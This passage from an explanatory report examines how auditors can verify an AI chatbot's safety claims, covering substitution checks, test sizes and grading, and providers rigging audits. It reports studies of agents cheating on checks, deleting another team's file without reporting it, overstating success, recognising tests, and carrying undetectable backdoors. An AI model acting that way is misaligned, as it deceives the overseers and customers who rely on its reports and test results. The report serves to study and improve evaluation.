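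Some services also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone, and Cai and colleagues consider comparing them to be the strongest software method. But the values vary slightly with the chip and the version of the serving software, so the auditor has to allow for small differences. Many providers return only a few log-probabilities or none. If a provider shared the random seed behind each answer, the auditor could do a stricter check by recomputing the answer.

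| Method | What the auditor needs | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking its name | Answers | Family or developer only, and easy to override |
| Text classifier | Thousands of answers from each candidate model | About 98% accuracy across models, about 50% on quantized copies |
| Model equality testing | Repeated answers to each prompt, and a reference sample | Median power of 77.4% in Gao and colleagues, under 20% on smaller quantized models in Cai and colleagues |
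| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt, and a reference copy that can score it | 0.39 to 0.64 on 4-bit copies, 0.05 to 0.13 on 8-bit copies (average power) |
| Log-probability comparison | Log-probabilities from the service and from a reference copy | Sensitive to quantization, but affected by chips and software |

### When only some answers come from another model

A service may use the named model for most requests and another for the rest, for example to save money or cope with busy periods. Suppose a share *s* of the answers comes from an alternative model *A*. The service's distribution is then

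*Q* = (1 − *s*)*P* + *sA*, so *Q* − *P* = *s*(*A* − *P*).

The gap between the service and the reference shrinks in proportion to *s*, so MMD², which measures the square of that gap, shrinks in proportion to *s*².

In a simple example, the named model opens its answer to a question about paracetamol with "The usual dose" 65% of the time and "Adults can take" 35% of the time, and the alternative model does the reverse. Here *k* is 1 if two answers open the same way and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the same model match with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and two from different models match with probability 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455. If the service uses only the alternative, MMD² = 0.545 + 0.545 − 2 × 0.455 = 0.18. If it uses the alternative for one answer in five, it opens with "The usual dose" 59% of the time, and MMD² falls to 0.2² × 0.18 = 0.0072.

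The auditor can make up for the weaker signal only by collecting more answers. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a standard comparison of two percentages needs about 42 answers from each model to tell 65% from 35%, and about 1,025 to tell 65% from 59%. A computer can easily collect that many, but 1,000 repetitions of a question about paracetamol would stand out from a clinic's normal use.

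The difference in answers is already small when the substitute is nearly identical to the original model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two 70B Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies of them. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the detection rate of equality testing fell to about 5%, no better than chance.

Partial changes also happen by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, though at their worst they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. When 16% of answers are affected, the squared discrepancy is about one fortieth of what it would be if all of them were.

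### Where the reference comes from

With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable computers can produce the reference. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, each a particular model on a particular host, covering four Llama models and nine companies. They flagged 11, including all of Perplexity's, and each audit cost less than $1. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. The test could not show why. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

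Developers of open models also have reason to check hosts, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published a checking tool after finding that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts, and extended it in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The tool focuses on *tool calls*, the structured requests a model sends to other software, such as a drug database. The version in the testing toolkit EvalScope sends a fixed set of prompts to the host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to its documentation, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

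Moonshot AI released a broader tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its Kimi K2.6 model. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tool's six checks. The first tests whether the host enforces the right settings. Moonshot had found that wrong settings caused many of the odd scores users reported, but it then found widespread differences between hosts that needed further explanation. The other checks cover reading text in images, other visual problems, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics problems require very long answers, which expose damage from quantization that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot plans to publish a leaderboard of hosts.

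These tools measure whether a host gets good results, so they can miss a substitute that does equally well on the chosen tasks. They can also fail a host that runs the genuine weights, for example with an outdated *chat template*, the rules that turn a conversation into the text the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, on running Kimi K2 with the vLLM serving program, recommends copies of the model with updated templates. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades, and its 2025 announcement promotes its own service as better performing.

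An auditor testing a reseller can get reference answers even for a closed model, by buying them from the developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at lower prices or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular ones. Their main method was *behavioural fingerprinting*, which meant sending specially written questions and finding which known model gave the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. For example, one reseller's "GPT-4o mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

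Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones used a substituted model. Fingerprinting missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the services without one. Equality testing missed about 19% and wrongly flagged about 5%. Those false-positive rates are too low to explain 11 mismatches out of 24, though any single verdict could still be wrong.

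For a clinic, the most worrying result is that a service can pass a fingerprint check and still get most medical test questions wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though fingerprinting had matched all three to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

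### Watching one service over time

When a developer serves its own closed model, an outside auditor has no independent copy to compare it with. The auditor can still save a sample of answers and compare later answers with it. This can show that the service has changed since the first sample, but not that it was running the advertised model at the start. A provider that had been using a cheaper model all along would pass every comparison.

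A fault or update can come at any time, so these checks have to be cheap enough to run often. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. Further training usually alters a model's weights throughout, so even this meaningless prompt can reveal the change. They tested the method on five small open models with changes as slight as one step of further training. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, while equality testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for equality testing.

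They then watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They detected none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The method works only where the service returns log-probabilities. Of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, 23% returned them.

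The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's output tokens. It uses prompts for which two tokens are equally likely to come first in the answer. A model picks a token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the token's score and *T* is the *temperature*, which controls randomness. If an update moves two tied scores apart by 0.05, the split at a temperature of 1 goes from 50–50 to about 51–49, which nobody would notice. At 0.01, it goes to more than 99–1, so one of the two tokens almost never appears.

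To find such prompts, they send very short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different replies. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In tests on small open models, the method scored 0.9 on the same scale. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

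*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes Stability Monitor, which repeatedly samples a service's answers, compares them using a permutation test and combines the evidence from successive checks. A public website, Stability Arena, shows the results. The monitor found large differences in stability between hosts of the same named model.

Frequent checks need a strict alarm threshold. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year, so the log-probability study counted a change only when a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the service became less safe, so it is mainly useful to the auditor for deciding when to repeat the safety test.

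To check the clinic's claim, someone would have to record the first sample of answers during the audit on 1 October, because monitoring that began in December could not detect a change made in the previous two months. The auditor could do this for a few dollars if the chatbot's interface allows the necessary settings. If the auditor published the prompts, the pharmacist could repeat the comparison, but, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, matching answers would not prove the system's identity, because the provider could have tuned the chatbot to those prompts. If the auditor kept the prompts secret, the pharmacist would have to trust the auditor to keep checking.

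## Testing a system's behaviour from outside

Suppose the pharmacist knows that the chatbot answering in December is the one the auditor tested in October. The auditor asked it many dosage questions and found no dangerous answers. The strength of this evidence for the provider's claim depends on how many questions the auditor asked, how closely they resembled the clinic's, how well the auditor graded the answers, and whether the chatbot could distinguish a test from real use.

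### What a clean result rules out

With *p* as the true rate of dangerous answers, the chance of a clean result from *n* independent questions is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system answers *n* test questions without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A limit of one failure in 10,000 therefore requires a test of about 30,000 questions. At this confidence level, a chatbot exactly at the limit would still pass one time in twenty.

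A chatbot has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate is one in 20,000, it will give 1.5 dangerous answers on average in 30,000, and it has only a 22% chance of giving none. Even a chatbot ten times better than the limit fails about a quarter of the time. The auditor can make the test fairer by allowing one dangerous answer, but this raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the test needs about 47,000 questions. The auditor also has to choose the rule in advance, because adding questions until the results look good will pass too many bad chatbots.

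A very low failure rate can still mean many failures in a popular service. A service that gives one dangerous answer per million conversations, and handles ten million conversations a day, gives ten dangerous answers every day. To show that the rate is no higher than that, a tester would have to ask three million questions without getting a dangerous answer. At a minute per answer, a pharmacist would need 50,000 hours to grade them, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. The clinic asks only about 10,000 dosage questions a year, so at the same rate it would expect one dangerous answer in a century. A regulator who has to count failures across all customers may therefore reject a failure rate that the clinic would accept.

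### Test questions and real questions

The rule of three assumes that the auditor's questions are independent and come from the same population as the clinic's. An auditor might write 300 basic questions and use software to produce 100 versions of each, with different names and wording. If the chatbot handles all versions of a question alike, the test has only 300 independent trials and can rule out rates above one in 100, but no lower. If it handles them partly alike, survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent questions by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 questions are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound rises to about one in 900.

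A large test can also contain very few questions of the kind that matter most to a particular customer. If only 30 of the auditor's questions were about infants and the system failed none of them, its failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about one in ten. At a clinic where 2% of questions concern infants, those failures alone could produce an overall failure rate of one in 500.

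A system's answer can depend as much on what it has already seen as on the question. This is especially true of *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, often in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The experiments measured *reward hacking*, which here meant cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An auditor who tests agents only one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat for a customer who runs them in teams.

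### Mistakes in grading

An auditor with 30,000 answers to grade will probably use another AI model for at least the first pass. If the grader detects only a share *c* of dangerous answers, the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no recorded failures is 3/(*cn*) rather than 3/*n*, so a grader that misses half of them doubles the bound. False alarms are easier to deal with, because a grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 will produce about 30, which a pharmacist can check in an afternoon.

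Models are poor at finding cheating in long records of agents' work. According to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, Meta's HackBench contains 169 agent runs in which people have marked the exact commands used to cheat. In 41 of these runs the agent cheated of its own accord, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted the cheating. A run contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one is used to cheat. The best grader, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false alarms. Only one other model scored above 53. These scores have little bearing on the clinic's test, because a two-line answer about a dose is much easier to grade than a record of a million characters. They are more relevant to companies that use agents for long tasks.

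Poor grading can make a system look more capable than it is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. They cheated in the other 37.1% of passes, for example by looking up published solutions. Two earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits covered different sets of runs, so better detection may explain only part of the higher rate in this study.

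*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat and uses software to detect when an agent takes them, rather than relying on a grader's judgement. This gives a reliable count of the planted cheats, though an agent may find other ways to cheat.

### Users who look for failures

Testers learn little from random questions about how a system behaves when somebody is trying to make it fail. An attacker chooses questions deliberately and can reuse any phrase that works. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In a November 2026 competition with 24 models, the attackers' success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

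If each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures and sharing what works. The success rate per attempt is useful for comparing models, but it isn't an upper bound on a determined attacker's chance of success.

The clinic's nurses have no reason to attack their own chatbot, but they may paste in a letter or web page that contains hidden instructions to it. This kind of attack is called *indirect prompt injection*. The auditor has to test for it separately, because 30,000 ordinary dosage questions would contain no such attacks.

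### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently in real use. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a chatbot has a failure rate of *p* in real use, but recognises a share *a* of the test questions and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the test is (1 − *a*)*p*, so a test of *n* questions with no failures gives an upper bound on *p* of 3/[(1 − *a*)*n*]. If the chatbot recognises 90% of the questions, a test of 30,000 questions with no failures rules out only rates above one in 1,000, and if it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound.

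*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a record and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. For each model, the researchers chose up to five questions that worked well on a fifth of the records, then scored each record by the share of answers that indicated a test. The models' ability to separate tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record about 89% of the time. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study did best.

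Some of that apparent skill could come from recognising writing styles. Li and colleagues attributed about 11% of the variation in scores to which model had written the answers in a real record, and they partly corrected for this. They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do so may never consider, during a test, whether it is being tested.

Some models say without prompting that they may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited by Li and colleagues, reports that the share of test runs in which the model voiced this suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a later case from a 2026 Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment. The model had mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the evaluator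 considered the results unreliable. A model that makes no such remarks may still have recognised the test, and researchers have found signs of this recognition in models' internal activity.

Establishing how much recognition changes behaviour is harder. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions are simulated and can do no harm. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. The clinic would need to know how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers to questions it takes for tests, compared with questions it takes for real ones. A score of 0.89 for telling the two apart does not measure that difference. Still, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,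 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

A model is probably less likely to recognise a test made up of dosage questions than an elaborate scenario in which an agent finds secret files and a chance to misuse them. A short question about paracetamol looks much the same whether it comes from a nurse or an auditor. The auditor can make the test more realistic by using questions that staff have actually asked, with patients' details removed. To test longer conversations, researchers sometimes delete the last answer from a real conversation and have the tested model write a new one. None of this helps if the provider itself recognises the audit and changes the answers.

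### Claims that something is absent

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments are relying on behavioural tests for claims that the tests cannot support. In their view, such tests are enough to support claims about bias, robustness to specified conditions, and the presence of a capability. For example, one successful break-in shows that a model can break into that kind of computer. But they think the tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

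Bayes' rule shows why a larger test may not help. Let *H* mean that the model has a hidden objective, and let *C* mean that the test finds nothing wrong. Then

odds of *H* after the test = odds of *H* before × *P*(*C* | *H*) / *P*(*C* | not *H*).

If the model conceals its objective perfectly, the two probabilities are equal, so the odds stay the same no matter how many questions the auditor asks.

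Defenders of safety cases can reply that these arguments are meant to justify adequate confidence, and that no industry waits for proof. Suppose the pharmacist thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has a hidden tendency to favour one manufacturer's drugs, despite the provider's promise that it doesn't. If a biased chatbot would pass the auditor's test 20% of the time and an unbiased one would always pass, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. That may well be low enough for a clinic choosing a chatbot.

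The calculation depends heavily on the 20% figure, which can't be estimated from the clean test. Researchers could estimate it by training several chatbots to have hidden biases and counting how many the auditor misses. But they can only plant biases they have thought of, and a model trained to favour a manufacturer whenever someone types its name may be much easier to detect than one that has learned to behave well in tests. If the true figure were 90%, the same clean result would lower the pharmacist's estimate of the chance of bias only from 10% to about 9%.

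The reply therefore works best where people have independent reasons to think that a model with the unwanted property would reveal it, and where a mistake would do limited harm. Seth and Sankarapu largely accept this, saying that behavioural tests are often adequate for properties that have moderate consequences and that testers can break into specific parts. They also regard safety cases based on such tests as legitimate evidence. They object to relying on these tests for the most serious risks, such as a capable model concealing a dangerous objective. In those cases, even a small remaining probability may be unacceptable, and the model's ability to conceal its objective is itself uncertain. They also concede that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to settle the question on their own.

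### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A mathematical proof shows that outside testing can fail to verify that a model has no *backdoor*, a secret way to change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest developer who trains a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for someone else and wants to plant a backdoor in it.

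Their construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The developer modifies the model to check for a valid signature in small details of the input. If it finds one, the model gives the answer the developer wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. A tester who found an input on which the two models differed would have found a valid signature without the key. If the signature scheme is secure, no tester with realistic computing power can do that, however many inputs they try.

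The theorem assumes that the developer plants the backdoor deliberately, the signature scheme is secure, inputs have enough room to hide a signature, and the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who could inspect the model might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues also described backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with the full model and its training data, but only for certain simple types of model and under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has a backdoor.

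Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the result in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They showed how to hide backdoors from people who have the weights, if the developer can scramble the model with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation, and they applied the idea to language models. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found a partial defence in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showing that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method asks the model about other, randomised inputs and works out the answer to the original question from the replies, so an input altered to trigger the backdoor never reaches the model. The proofs require the correct answers to follow certain mathematical patterns, such as being close to a linear function, and advice about medicines has no known pattern of that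 kind.

The clinic's figure of one in 10,000 still holds for ordinary use, despite the theorem. A nurse's ordinary question has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the backdoor adds almost nothing to the rate of dangerous answers, and the rule of three still applies. But the test cannot rule out that someone could make the chatbot give a dangerous answer on demand.

### What a public comparison can tell a user

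A customer who can't pay for a large test can look at independent public ones. Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks, and reports on 78 models. The company writes the tasks and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. Its reward hacking benchmark scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

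| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A company choosing an agent to work unsupervised would have good reason to prefer a model near the top, at least until it had tested the agents on its own tasks.

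An average over 25 scenarios can hide very different patterns. A model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario gets the same score as one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. With the second model, a customer whose work resembles that one scenario would encounter far more cheating than other customers, so the results for individual environments, which Gray Swan also publishes, are worth checking. Repeating a scenario doesn't widen the range of scenarios tested. Even if the 25 were a random sample of the work agents do, a model that never cheated in any of them could still cheat consistently in about one in nine kinds of task.

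The scenarios are not a random sample, so the scores don't predict how often agents cheat in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) instead examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents, taken from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own use. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. These rates come from a particular group of users and count different behaviour from Gray Swan's.

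A low score for reward hacking is almost irrelevant to whether the clinic's chatbot gives the right dose. Gray Swan's separate benchmark for sycophancy is more relevant, because a chatbot might agree with a nurse who suggests a wrong dose. Rankings also change from one hazard to another. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Faisal notes that they were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection.

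Customers also have to trust Gray Swan to some extent, because the tasks are private and outsiders can't check whether they are sensible. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Permission to test

A company's terms of service can discourage outsiders from testing its system. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies on their scorecard restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses that could cover it. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses against using their services for competing products. Those five clauses may not apply to a university that measures dosage errors, because it isn't building a rival chatbot. But its lawyers may not want to take the risk,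 and a company can close an account without going to court. Gao and colleagues' equality tests depend on outsiders being free to compare hosting companies, but one such company, Together AI, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Companies sometimes enforce these clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent safety researcher.

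*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise two protections for public-interest safety research. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued for work done in good faith, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical protection matters because a researcher testing safeguards may send the same messages as a criminal. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose a safe harbour in regulation, covering good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

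Providers have reasonable objections to limits on suspending researchers' accounts. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and a competitor could collect thousands of answers to train its own model and call it benchmarking. A provider that must establish a user's intentions before suspending an account may act too late. Registering researchers in advance would reduce these risks, but if the provider decides who qualifies, it can exclude its critics.

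Abraham and Bucknall's conditions could also exclude useful testers. A ban on commercial purposes might rule out paid auditors and companies such as Gray Swan. Full disclosure of methods would conflict with keeping test questions private, and advance notice would give the provider time to prepare. Better conditions would let testers charge for their work, deposit their questions confidentially with a third party, and notify the provider after the test, with earlier warning of any serious vulnerability.

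Even without such rules, the clinic can ask for a contract clause that lets an auditor of its choice test the chatbot and publish the results. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get one, but a national health service buying for thousands of clinics probably has it. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the provider would also need that company's permission.

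## When the provider controls what the verifier sees

A contract may give the clinic's auditor the right to test the chatbot, but the provider still runs the computers that produce the answers. The provider may also choose which system the auditor reaches and which results others can read. To judge a favourable report, the pharmacist has to ask whether a provider with an unsafe chatbot could have published the same one.

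### What a favourable report is worth

Bayes' rule applies to a provider's report *R* in the same way as to a clean test for hidden objectives:

odds of compliance after *R* = odds before × *P*(*R* | compliant) / *P*(*R* | non-compliant).

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. If compliant and non-compliant providers are equally likely to produce the report, the ratio is one, and the report should not change anyone's mind about whether the provider complies, however long or detailed it is. A company's statement on its web page that it takes patient safety seriously has a ratio close to one, because any company can write that.

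A clean result from an honest test of 30,000 questions is much better evidence. A chatbot ten times better than the provider's limit has a 74% chance of passing, while one exactly at the limit, which just breaks the claim, has a 5% chance. The first chance is about 15 times the second, so a pharmacist who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand would be about 94% sure after a pass that the chatbot is the better one.

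If one in ten providers of the worse chatbot would rig the test, the chance of a clean result from that chatbot rises to 14.5%, the ratio falls to about 5, and the pharmacist ends up about 84% sure. A larger test could not raise the ratio above 10. Even if every good chatbot passed and every honestly tested bad one failed, a tenth of the bad ones would still pass because their providers had rigged the test.

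### Altering what the verifier finds

In 2024, Japanese regulators were checking for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads. Reuters (2025) obtained internal documents showing that Meta knew about these searches. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. The documents described the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 of these ads a week, and for four days they found none. Japan did not introduce the compulsory identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared, and Meta later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States and Europe.

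Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. People in Japan did see fewer of those scams as a result, but the regulators' searches no longer measured how common scams were. If their keywords reached 500 out of 10,000 scam ads, deleting those 500 would cut the regulators' count to zero but the real number by only 5%. Screening every advertiser would also have left the search results empty, so the regulators could not tell from their searches which of the two the company had done.

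On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken EU law in its handling of scam ads, and said its investigation had uncovered millions of deceptive ads, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta firmly rejects the findings.

Volkswagen had earlier automated this kind of deception. It sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that cheated on emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected an official test and turned on the full pollution controls only while it lasted. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. A clean car and a rigged one would both pass in the laboratory, so a pass had a likelihood ratio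 of one and gave the regulator no evidence of which kind it had tested, however often it repeated the test. Only measuring emissions in ordinary driving could distinguish them. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

An AI provider that knows which account belongs to the auditor could do this with much less engineering. It could give that account a stricter filter or more reasoning time, and the model would not need to recognise the test.

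### Choosing which system to submit

A provider can also submit a different system from the one it releases. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, lets people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1417, which heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* places above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

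Meta had disclosed this in fine print, describing the entry as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality", according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The entry's name also included the word "Experimental". LMArena nevertheless said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the released model to the leaderboard. AI News reported that the released model did worse than several older competing models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

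The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but most people who read the score would never use that version. LMArena could test the released version because Meta had published its weights. With a closed model, outsiders would have had to rely on the company to tell them which version they were getting. The clinic's provider could similarly submit a cautious version that refers every difficult question to a pharmacist, then sell a more helpful one that tries to answer them all.

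### Choosing which results to publish

A provider can mislead people even if every result it publishes is true and concerns the right system. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, chance alone will lift the highest score about two standard errors above the true level.

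LMArena disputes how much this matters. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit several versions. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

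Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. LMArena has the better argument about the effect of luck, because selecting a version does not bias votes cast afterward. But a version that is good at pleasing Arena's voters and little else would still score well on new votes.

A safety audit is usually a single test, with no later results to correct it. Suppose the clinic's provider pays for 20 separate tests of 30,000 questions each and publishes only a clean one. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 has a 64% chance of at least one clean result, and a chatbot ten times safer is almost certain to have one. The likelihood ratio favoring the safer chatbot therefore drops from about 15 to about 1.6. The published report would read exactly the same, but it should raise the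 pharmacist's confidence that the chatbot is the safer one from 50% to only about 61%.

The pharmacist therefore needs to know how many tests the provider ran. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. An auditor could do much the same by registering each test with a third party before it starts, so that anyone could see if a result was missing.

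### How few answers a provider has to change

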